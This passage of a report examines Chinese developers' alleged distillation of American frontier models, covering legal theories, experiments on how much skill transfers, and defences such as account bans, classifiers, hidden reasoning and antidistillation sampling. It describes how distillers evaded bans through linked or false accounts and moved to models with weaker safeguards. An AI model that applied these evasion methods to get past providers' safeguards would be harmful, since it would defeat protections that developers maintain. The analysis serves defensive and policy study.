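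A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If a Chinese developer buys answers from a reseller, the reseller has broken the terms. The model's owner might sue the developer for encouraging that breach, but this is harder than suing its own customer. A company that finds another model's answers on public web pages, as DeepSeek says happened with V3-Base, may never have agreed to any terms.

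Lambert says the ban on training competing models has gone largely unenforced. Before the recent cases involving Chinese companies, he knew of only one prominent case of a developer restricting a company's accounts. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused the three Chinese developers, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A developer doesn't necessarily lose its rights by failing to enforce them earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic both state that a delay in enforcing their terms is not a waiver.

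### False accounts and computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the CFAA.

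This view protects a distiller that opens an account in its own name. The developer allowed it to send prompts and read the answers, and its plan to train a rival model concerns only why it used that access. A distiller that returns under a false name after the developer closes its account has a weaker defence, because it has evaded a restriction on access.

Sokhansanj compares the false accounts to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions. The defendants had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get past its identity check and extract protected records. The comparison isn't exact, because a distiller who invents a customer gets its own account and sees what any customer would see, whereas the defendants in *Cuomo* reached records meant for particular people. A prosecutor would have a better case if the distiller had used stolen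 credentials or had returned after a ban.

The CFAA therefore applies to how the distiller got the answers, but not to training the student on them, which happens later on the distiller's own computers. A court could punish the distiller for using false accounts without deciding that the developer owned anything the student had learned.

### Musk's testimony and the charge of double standards

The most prominent admission of distillation came from an American developer, xAI. On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk was testifying in his lawsuit over OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its non-profit mission when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered, "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies." When the lawyer asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the admission perhaps the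 biggest revelation of the trial so far.

Musk later told the court that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI", according to TechRound, citing Reuters. He may have been describing something milder than distillation, since checking a model against a competitor's is different from training on the competitor's answers. In the reported exchanges, he didn't say how much of OpenAI's output xAI had used or for which models. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. A common practice can still breach a contract, but xAI's example makes it harder to present distillation as something only Chinese companies do.

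China's commerce ministry made the same complaint in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Lambert supports this in part, saying that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. But those Chinese developers had published their models' weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid distilling their models, so the xAI case is a better example of a double standard.

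Critics also object that American developers built their models on other people's work. After Anthropic accused the Chinese companies, Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That came to about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, according to Lichtenberg.

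In the book authors' case against Anthropic, a California court ruled before the settlement that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about the pirated copies proceed. Lambert and Sokhansanj similarly distinguish training on a model's outputs from the way a company got them. Applied consistently, this distinction would mean that copyright law allows Anthropic to train on books it had bought and a competitor to train on Claude's answers, but it would not excuse piracy or the use of false accounts.

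The developers' own terms add to the sense of unfairness. OpenAI may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, but it bars those users from training a competing model on its answers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same imbalance, although both companies' business agreements rule out training on customers' data by default. Sokhansanj warns that economic power would become further concentrated if companies that have learned from everyone else had a legal right to stop others from learning from their models.

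### The reply from developers

Developers answer that the reported campaigns differ from ordinary research in their scale and deception. Lambert and Sokhansanj accept the point about deception. Scale matters less in law, because asking a model more questions strengthens a trade secret claim but doesn't create a copyright or a patent. The scale also varied greatly between the accused companies. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude may have been closer to normal industry practice, though Anthropic could count only the activity it had detected on its own service.

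Their economic argument is that distillation lets competitors avoid costs that the original developer has to recover. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. A Chinese developer that saves some of that expense can charge less or give its model away. If this happens often enough, American companies may have less reason to invest.

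But American law doesn't usually protect an investment just because it was expensive. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory didn't give its publisher copyright in the listings. Congress could create a new right in model outputs, but it would have to weigh the extra incentive to invest against the loss of competition. Lambert also cites the writer Kevin Xu's suggestion that distillation may help the leading laboratories in the long run, because companies that depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to overtake those laboratories.

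Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that the danger grows if their developers publish the weights. Sokhansanj wants the government to test whether distilled models lose these safeguards and whether existing open models already provide the same dangerous abilities. If distillation proved to be a serious risk, he would accept stronger measures. But a model built without distillation could be just as dangerous, so the safety argument doesn't depend on ownership, and it supports safety rules for models more than property rights in their answers.

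### What this leaves for a veto to block

Distillation leaves the weights with the developer, so a veto over asset transfers could apply only to the model's answers or to what a student model learns from them. The developer's terms give the customer ownership of the answers, and neither copyright nor patent law gives the developer ownership of the skill the student model has learned. If that is right, there is no asset for a clause on the "transfer of assets" to cover. This is an inference from the law and the contracts, since neither Lambert nor Sokhansanj discusses ownership vetoes.

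A government lawyer might reply that OpenAI does transfer something, because it assigns its rights in each answer to the customer. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because OpenAI would then need the government's consent for every answer to every user, to transfer rights that probably don't exist.

A successful trade secret claim would identify an asset, but the veto still wouldn't apply. A special share restricts what the company may do, and a company whose secret someone obtained through false accounts hasn't agreed to transfer anything. The contract claim wouldn't help the government either, because it belongs to the developer, which can sue, settle or do nothing. Owning shares doesn't entitle a government to bring the claim itself.

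Legislators can avoid part of this problem by defining assets more broadly than property law does, as Parliament did in the British investment Act. But that Act still applies only if the distiller has gained a right to use the asset, and a distiller can learn from a model's answers without one.

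## How much capability passes through outputs

An ownership veto withholds less when a foreign company can learn more from a model's answers. Researchers can measure that learning if they have three scores on the same test: the teacher's, the student's, and that of a control, which starts as the same model as the student but trains without the teacher. The share of the gap that distillation closes is then

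Share closed = (student − control) ÷ (teacher − control)

If the teacher scores 80, the control 50 and the student 65, distillation has closed half the gap between the control and the teacher. Many experiments leave out one of the three scores, and neither the accused Chinese companies nor their accusers have published all three for any of the disputed models.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

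An early experiment suggested that distillers gained much less than they appeared to. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the models improved little or not at all. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had mistaken it for accuracy.

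Copying one narrow skill worked better than imitating ChatGPT broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people had typed into Google, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before any imitation and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered the model's score to 15. Training it instead on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised its score to 27, which closed 64% of the original gap. The researchers concluded that a distiller could copy a particular skill, but that a better base model would help more than further broad imitation.

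ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained little step-by-step reasoning. Two years later, DeepSeek's researchers tested whether a student could learn from a teacher that reasoned at length. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, they used R1 to collect about 600,000 examples of reasoning, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained six smaller open models on the combined set. One was a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. For comparison, they trained the same base model on mathematics, coding and science problems by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

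| Test | Control (reinforcement learning) | Student (R1's examples) | Teacher (R1) | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 78% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 | 66% |

The student trained only on R1's text, without its probabilities, so an outsider could use the same method. On competition mathematics, the student scored within about 7 points of R1, which is about 20 times its size. This is the best published evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text can transfer reasoning as well as style.

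This is still only indirect evidence about unauthorised distillation, because DeepSeek was copying its own model. It had R1's complete reasoning, which American developers usually hide from customers. It could also ask R1 as many questions as it liked, check the answers and discard the bad examples without having its accounts closed. An outsider using the same method on a model with hidden reasoning would probably close less of the gap.

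The control also overstates how much distillation would matter to a leading developer. With reinforcement learning alone, the 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% on AIME, while the much larger V3-Base scored 77.9%, close to R1's score. A company with a strong base model can therefore develop much of this skill without a teacher. Most distillation experiments use small students, for which a teacher matters more, so their results don't apply directly to a model the size of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

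### What outsiders can do with text alone

Research since 2025 has concentrated on the main weakness of ordinary black-box distillation, which is that it never trains the student on its own answers. Ye and colleagues introduced one solution in 2025, generative adversarial distillation (GAD). It trains a second model, the critic, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that the critic scores highly. Ye and colleagues reported that a Qwen model with 14 billion weights became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of answers to ordinary chat requests.

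GAD is slow and unstable to train. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler method that teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own earlier ones, and it trained about ten times faster. They tested it on four students with 3 to 14 billion weights, again using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, and it matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault in GAD. The student writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences between their scores. But the critic only has to score the teacher's answer above the student's, so it can give all the student's answers nearly the same score. In one GAD run with a 3-billion-weight student, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had almost no spread in their scores. Cui and colleagues reduced this to less than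 2% by changing the critic's training to keep the scores apart.

These methods make distillation cheaper and more reliable, but their evaluations only partly answer the question from 2023. An AI grader that compares two chat answers may reward the teacher's style, as the paid raters did. A student that matches GPT-5-Chat on everyday requests may still be much worse at difficult mathematics.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) measured resemblance more directly. Hasan trained Qwen and Llama students on larger models' answers, using 5,000 prompts divided between training and testing. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the Qwen student's similarity to its teacher rose from 0.788 to 0.862, and the Llama student's from 0.814 to 0.874. Hasan then gave another model pairs of answers to the same prompt and asked it to pick the teacher's.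 For Qwen, it picked correctly 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The remaining differences were clearest in formatting, technical questions and prompts with small changes. Hasan's student had become harder to tell from its teacher. But resemblance doesn't measure ability, because a student can sound like its teacher and get the answer wrong, or solve the same problem in quite different words.

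### Mathematics and code with checkable answers

*EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used problems whose answers a program could check, so style couldn't raise the score. The teacher was Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the largest student was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The mathematics score below combines six recent competition tests, and the code score five programming tests.

| How Qwen3-8B trained | Mathematics | Code |
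|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.43 | 48.34 |
| On a teacher's answers | 16.60 | 48.25 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 32.79 | 51.94 |
| EvoOPD, reinforcement learning with a teacher's feedback | 46.89 | 53.29 |

Training on a teacher's answers had almost no effect. This was also true of the two smaller students, whose overall scores changed by at most 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone doubled the mathematics score, and the teacher's feedback added another 14 points. The teacher added much less in code.

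EvoOPD adds a teacher to the kind of trial and error that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The teacher reads a wrong attempt, finds the mistake and writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers then compute how likely the student would be to write each token of the mistaken passage again, with and without the hint:

d = log q(token | prompt, hint, earlier tokens) − log q(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

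Suppose the student gave a mistaken token a probability of 0.6, and the hint reduces this to 0.2. Then *d* is log(0.2 ÷ 0.6), or −1.10. A negative *d* suggests that the token was part of the error, so the training discourages it more strongly. If a quarter of the attempts were correct, a wrong attempt starts with an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 (this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation), and a suspect token in it gets a lower figure:

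A′ = A + (λ × |A| ÷ κ) × d

Here λ sets the strength of the correction and κ limits how much *d* can contribute to it. With λ = 1 and κ = 2, chosen for illustration, the token's advantage falls from −0.25 to about −0.39. The student learns which part of its work to change, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning penalises every token in a wrong attempt equally. The method gets this detail from the student's own probabilities, so the distiller doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

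The researchers also measured the teacher's contribution by removing its feedback and keeping the rest of the method. For their smallest student, with 1.7 billion weights, the mathematics score was 16.46 without feedback and 24.97 with it. The quality of the questions mattered much more than their number. Asking for feedback without the method's rules about what to request raised the score only to 18.00, though it used 144 million teacher tokens, compared with 187 million for the full method.

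The main results don't include Gemini's own scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap with Gemini the students closed. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its longer reasoning mode switched off. Some of the improvement may have come from the student learning to use abilities it already had, and the gain might be smaller with that mode on.

### Agents that learn from a teacher's corrections

Copying is harder when a model has to take many actions in a row. An agent that books a flight or fills a shopping basket may take dozens of steps, and a wrong click can put it on a page that never appeared in the teacher's demonstrations. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes only about 36% of 20-step tasks.

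In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) took student models already trained to copy a teacher model's successful demonstrations and had them attempt tasks. The teacher then found the first mistake in each failed attempt and rewrote the steps from there. On TimeWarp, a test that uses versions of websites from different periods, this raised the students' success rate by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over the alternatives, which included copying demonstrations and reinforcement learning. The improvement also carried over to live websites.

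The researchers found that the teacher's wording was another obstacle. The teacher's corrections were several times more surprising to a small student than its own text, and the reasoning was up to ten times more surprising. The actions that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the training loss, so training mostly taught the student to write like the teacher. Ishmam and Marino reduced this problem by having the teacher write each correction in the student's style. Their result helps explain why the students of 2023 learned style so much more readily than ability.

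The reported gains are improvements over other students, so they don't show how much of the teacher's skill the student still lacks. They do show that demonstrations alone fail to transfer a good deal of that skill and that corrections recover some of it.

### What limits the transfer

The student's base model matters most in the published comparisons. DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same 800,000 examples, yet on AIME the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, the one with 14 billion 69.7%, and the one with 32 billion 72.6%. Size explains only part of the difference, since a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, about the same as the 14-billion Qwen model. Qwen's earlier training had presumably prepared it better for mathematics. A company with a weak base model can't make up for that by collecting more answers of the same kind.

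A student improves mainly on tasks that resemble its training prompts, as the Natural Questions experiment showed. Hasan found that prompts on which the teacher and student disagreed worked no better, on the whole, than a random selection spread evenly across categories, though they should have been the most instructive. A distiller can target one skill, but it has to ask about nearly everything to get a broadly capable model. If the Chinese companies concentrated on coding and tool use, as Anthropic reported, they probably gained much more in those areas than elsewhere.

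Hiding a model's reasoning should also make it harder to copy, although no published experiment isolates the effect. DeepSeek's students improved greatly after ordinary fine-tuning on full reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues' students gained nothing from the same method on a teacher's answers. But DeepSeek also used many more examples and different base models. A fair test would train two copies of the same student on the same problems, one with the teacher's full reasoning and the other with only the visible answers. Until someone runs this test on a leading American model, it will be hard to know how much hiding the reasoning protects it.

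Some skills come from practice. The teacher's final answer to a programming problem doesn't show how to recover from the student's mistakes, because the teacher didn't make them. The newer methods deal with this by having the teacher comment on the student's attempts, or by training a critic to take the teacher's place.

A company that wants comments on its student's latest mistakes must keep querying the teacher during training, so closing its accounts would stop the process. A critic, by contrast, can learn from answers collected earlier. Cui and colleagues list this as an advantage of the adversarial method because it saves the cost of repeated queries. It would also let a company continue training after losing access, though only with the prompts and answers it had already saved.

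### What 16 million exchanges amount to

The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies sound like an enormous amount of data. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they contain

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

DeepSeek reported training V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the collected text would be about 0.2% of that. No company could build a base model from 32 billion tokens of answers and expect it to compete with V3. If these exchanges helped, they helped mainly late in training, when a model that already has broad knowledge learns to reason, write code or use tools.

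At those stages, DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to produce the results in the first table, a twentieth of the 16 million exchanges. With their full method, Zhu and colleagues used 187 million teacher tokens for their smallest student, about 0.6% of 32 billion. So the 0.2% figure shows that American outputs can't have replaced pre-training, but it is almost no help in estimating how good the finished models would have been without them.

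The answers would also have been cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on the American agencies' list. At that price, the bill for 32 billion tokens is

32,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

A model five times as expensive would bring the total to $2.4 million. The calculation excludes charges for prompts and failed attempts, resellers' fees, and the wages of the engineers who clean the data. Longer answers would raise the total in proportion.

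DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $4,500, a negligible addition to the $5.6 million training cost that the agencies called misleading. Their complaint makes more sense if it refers to what the data would have cost to create independently. If a human expert needed an hour for each example and earned $50 an hour, 150,000 examples would cost $7.5 million. The hour and the wage are only assumptions, but they show how an answer can be worth far more to the distiller than its price.

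A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a developer can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times to train a local model, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carried the report.

### Whether distillation explains China's progress

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges across Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba and the earlier accusations. DeepSeek accounts for about 0.3% of them. Yet DeepSeek did more than any other Chinese company to close the gap with American models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress depends on the number of answers collected.

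But the total covers only exchanges with Claude. If DeepSeek relied mainly on OpenAI's models, as its accusers first alleged, the total leaves those exchanges out. DeepSeek's small share shows that the volume of exchanges with Claude is a poor measure of benefit, but DeepSeek may still have gained a lot from distillation.

Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models provide a different kind of evidence. SCSP tracks this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate reading of the chart, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead had grown to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3.

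So most of the narrowing came before late 2024, and the accusers date nearly all of the activity they describe to after that. The gap then widened during 2025, while several of the alleged campaigns were under way. This timing counts against the American official's claim that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. It fits better with the two insiders' view that distillation was one factor among several.

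But it doesn't refute the claim. Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 and 2024 without anyone reporting it, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers were openly using o1's answers by November 2024. American developers also moved faster in 2025, so the gap might have grown further without distillation. SCSP warns that benchmark scores can't separate a company's own progress from what it gained by copying.

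### The delays of November 2026

If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese developers should slow down when they lose access to American models, and by late November 2026 there were signs of this. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

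The same report describes a second obstacle, the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to chips. The source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

Moonshot's forecast provides almost no evidence about distillation, because it depends on losing computing power. Z.AI's delay provides more. When Reuters published its report, the chip rule was only a week old and the 90-day grace period for existing suppliers had barely begun, so the rule itself can explain little of the delay up to that point.

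But suppliers may have acted early. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia after the United States tightened its rules. This suggests that some data centres had already lost Chinese customers. GLM-5.5 was also a large project, with about 3 trillion weights. GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released that same week, was based on a model with 750 billion. A project four times larger can run late for reasons unrelated to American policy.

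Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation should mainly affect post-training, the later stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. This should delay the updates companies release between flagships. He expects limits on computing power to mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagships. By this reasoning, fewer or weaker updates would suggest that blocked distillation is the cause, while late flagships would suggest limited computing power.

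Z.AI doesn't fit this division neatly. It released an update, while the source blamed distillation safeguards for part of the flagship's delay. The two can be consistent, since a flagship also needs post-training, but the release schedule alone doesn't show the cause. Whether GLM-5.4 would have been better with more answers from American models is unknown.

Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. But after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report cited by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. The reported switch suggests that Moonshot still finds American outputs useful, though even a small improvement might justify the effort, given how little the answers cost.

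Other testimony suggests a larger effect. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) relays an article in the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, in which a researcher at a large Chinese company said that useful data once available in a single attempt might now take ten. Someone who works in the AI data business thought the effect on Chinese models might exceed that of the chip limits. Both spoke anonymously, and 36Kr's article has since disappeared from its site. Their remarks are also about the effort of getting data, which can rise tenfold without making a finished model much worse.

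The gap between American and Chinese models did grow that autumn. Tom's Hardware writes that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. It suggests that the Chinese lag, estimated at three to six months, could grow to as many as nine. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index, and American developers had released much stronger models. Either change would be expected to widen the gap, even if Chinese developers had kept full access to American outputs and chips.

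### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train three versions of one base model with the same computing budget. The first would learn from an American model's answers. The second would learn from the same number of examples written by the developer's own best model and by human experts. The third would use reinforcement learning without a teacher. Researchers would then give all three the same further reinforcement learning and compare them on new problems, including some that the American model's answers hadn't covered.

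The further training matters because an early advantage may not last. If the three versions ended up with similar scores, distillation would have saved time or money without raising the level the developer could reach. If the version trained on American answers stayed well ahead, the American official's claim would be much more plausible. Reporting the share of the gap closed for each skill would also show whether a distiller gains mainly in one area, such as coding.

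American developers could run part of this test themselves. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3-Base, so if Anthropic still has the 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, it could fine-tune V3-Base on them and compare the result with a version fine-tuned on other data. OpenAI could do the same with the outputs it says DeepSeek collected. The results would show how much DeepSeek could have gained from the outputs, though they wouldn't prove what it did with them.

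## Whether developers can detect and limit unauthorised distillation

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but nobody outside the companies has measured by how much. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which described its first defences in February 2026, added to them over the summer and reported results in October.

The campaigns have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes about 190 million exchanges between March and July to five Chinese companies, 12 times the total Anthropic announced in February. Alibaba accounts for 151 million and Moonshot for 23 million. DeepSeek accounts for 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times its February figure, so its small share of the earlier counts is weaker evidence than it seemed. However, all of these exchanges came long after R1.

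The increase may partly reflect better detection. Not every exchange was a training example, either. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, saving at least some of those answers for training. But the February bans clearly didn't deter distillers.

### Identity checks and the search for linked accounts

In February Anthropic tightened its identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters used most. By September it could also demand proof of identity when it saw signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that didn't comply. An honest customer who triggers a check has to hand over documents or lose access. Anthropic hasn't published how many people it checks or how many fail. The checks do little to stop people using stolen credentials,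 because the account belongs to a genuine customer.

A single distillation prompt can look like ordinary work, so Anthropic looks for links between accounts and tries to trace whole networks to one organisation. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account on average. A software company running automated agents might send as many from one account, so volume alone is a poor signal. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic has since become faster and says it sometimes bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

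Anthropic also uses classifiers, models trained to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage system. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of this design in a system built to stop jailbreaks. An earlier classifier in that system, which read both sides of every conversation, had needed 50% more computing power. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little computing power screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. If the first wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests.

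Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for its distillation classifiers. At 0.1%, they would block 10,000 of every 10 million legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifiers caught them all, about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. A legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request that produced no answer. Blocking also reduces Anthropic's revenue, and the company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

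### Hiding the reasoning

To protect the reasoning traces that distillers value most, OpenAI and Anthropic give customers only summaries of them (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*). A summary shows the general approach but omits many of the steps a student model would learn from. Without those steps, customers also have more trouble finding where an answer went wrong.

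Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic gives API customers an encrypted copy, which their software sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that blocks a known way of accessing this reasoning. The API now accepts the encrypted copy only if the preceding instructions, tools and messages are unchanged. Otherwise the customer gets an error, or can choose to continue without the old reasoning.

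The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other recent models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August. Some models also ignore reasoning that an unrelated account produced, which makes it harder for distillers to keep using transcripts after a ban.

These rules cause extra work for legitimate developers. A program may need rewriting if it shortens long conversations to save money or changes the available tools partway through. Continuing without the old reasoning avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

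### What Anthropic's figure of up to 99% counts

The most prominent measurement comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which says "early evidence" suggests that the new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic was counting the number of reasoning tokens extracted from Claude, which had become "10 to 100 times lower". The figure therefore doesn't cover ordinary answers or measure how much any student model learned.

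If Anthropic's defences had cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by the same 90% to 99%, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained. DeepSeek used only about 600,000 reasoning examples to train its six smaller models. Not every exchange would have yielded a usable example, but even a 99% cut could leave a large distiller with enough to train on. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

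Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises:

Measured extraction = actual extraction × share detected

Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units and Anthropic detected 80% of them, so it measured 80. If they now extract 20 units and Anthropic detects 40%, it measures 8. Measured extraction has then fallen by 90%, but actual extraction by only 80%. Anthropic's detection may well have improved instead, in which case the actual fall would be larger than the measured one. An outside auditor would need access to the traffic to check, and no independent audit has appeared.

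Some of the traffic may have gone elsewhere. According to Anthropic's September report, which predates the October figures, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models fits the same pattern. KultureGeek points out that a fall in this traffic on Anthropic's platform doesn't prove that distillers have stopped or that they aren't using other providers.

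Even so, switching to another model sets a distiller back if the replacement is a worse teacher. A fall of this size would be a real obstacle for a distiller that wanted Claude's reasoning in particular, and it is consistent with the claim that safeguards contributed to the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

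### Altering answers so that they teach less

Another approach leaves the reasoning visible but makes it less useful for training a student model. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the teacher picks each token. The developer uses its own small proxy model in place of the unknown student to estimate which tokens would make a student worse if it trained on them. It then has the teacher choose those tokens more often.

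To get the estimate, the developer shifts the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. Tokens that become more likely after the shift are the harmful ones, because training on them would push a student in the same direction. Let *p* be the teacher's usual probability for a token and *h* its estimated harm to the student. With the temperature set to 1, the teacher picks tokens in proportion to

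p × exp(λ × h)

The developer sets λ, the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher answers normally. Suppose the teacher would normally pick token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and λ × *h* is 0 for A and 0.7 for B. The weights become 0.6 and about 0.81, so the teacher picks B about 57% of the time instead of 40%. If both tokens lead to a good answer, the customer is no worse off. But as λ grows, the teacher increasingly picks tokens that make its answers worse.

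Libon and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student lost about 40% of its accuracy at a setting where the teacher lost about 20%. This was much better than making the teacher's choices more random, but few paying customers would accept such a loss in the teacher's accuracy. The developer also has to run the proxy alongside the teacher. The teacher in these tests had 7 billion weights and the student 3 billion, so the results may not apply to a leading model.

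Companies already use milder versions of this defence. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API could add descriptions of invented tools to a session's instructions. A student model trained on those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist. The researchers count summarising a model's reasoning as the same kind of defence because it also changes what the distiller receives. No published test shows how much either measure reduces what a student learns from a leading model.

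### How researchers say defences should be tested

Most tests of altered answers have assumed that the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a result means little unless the test states how many queries the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and see. The number of queries and the number of prompts differ because good prompts are expensive to produce, while repeating one takes only another query.

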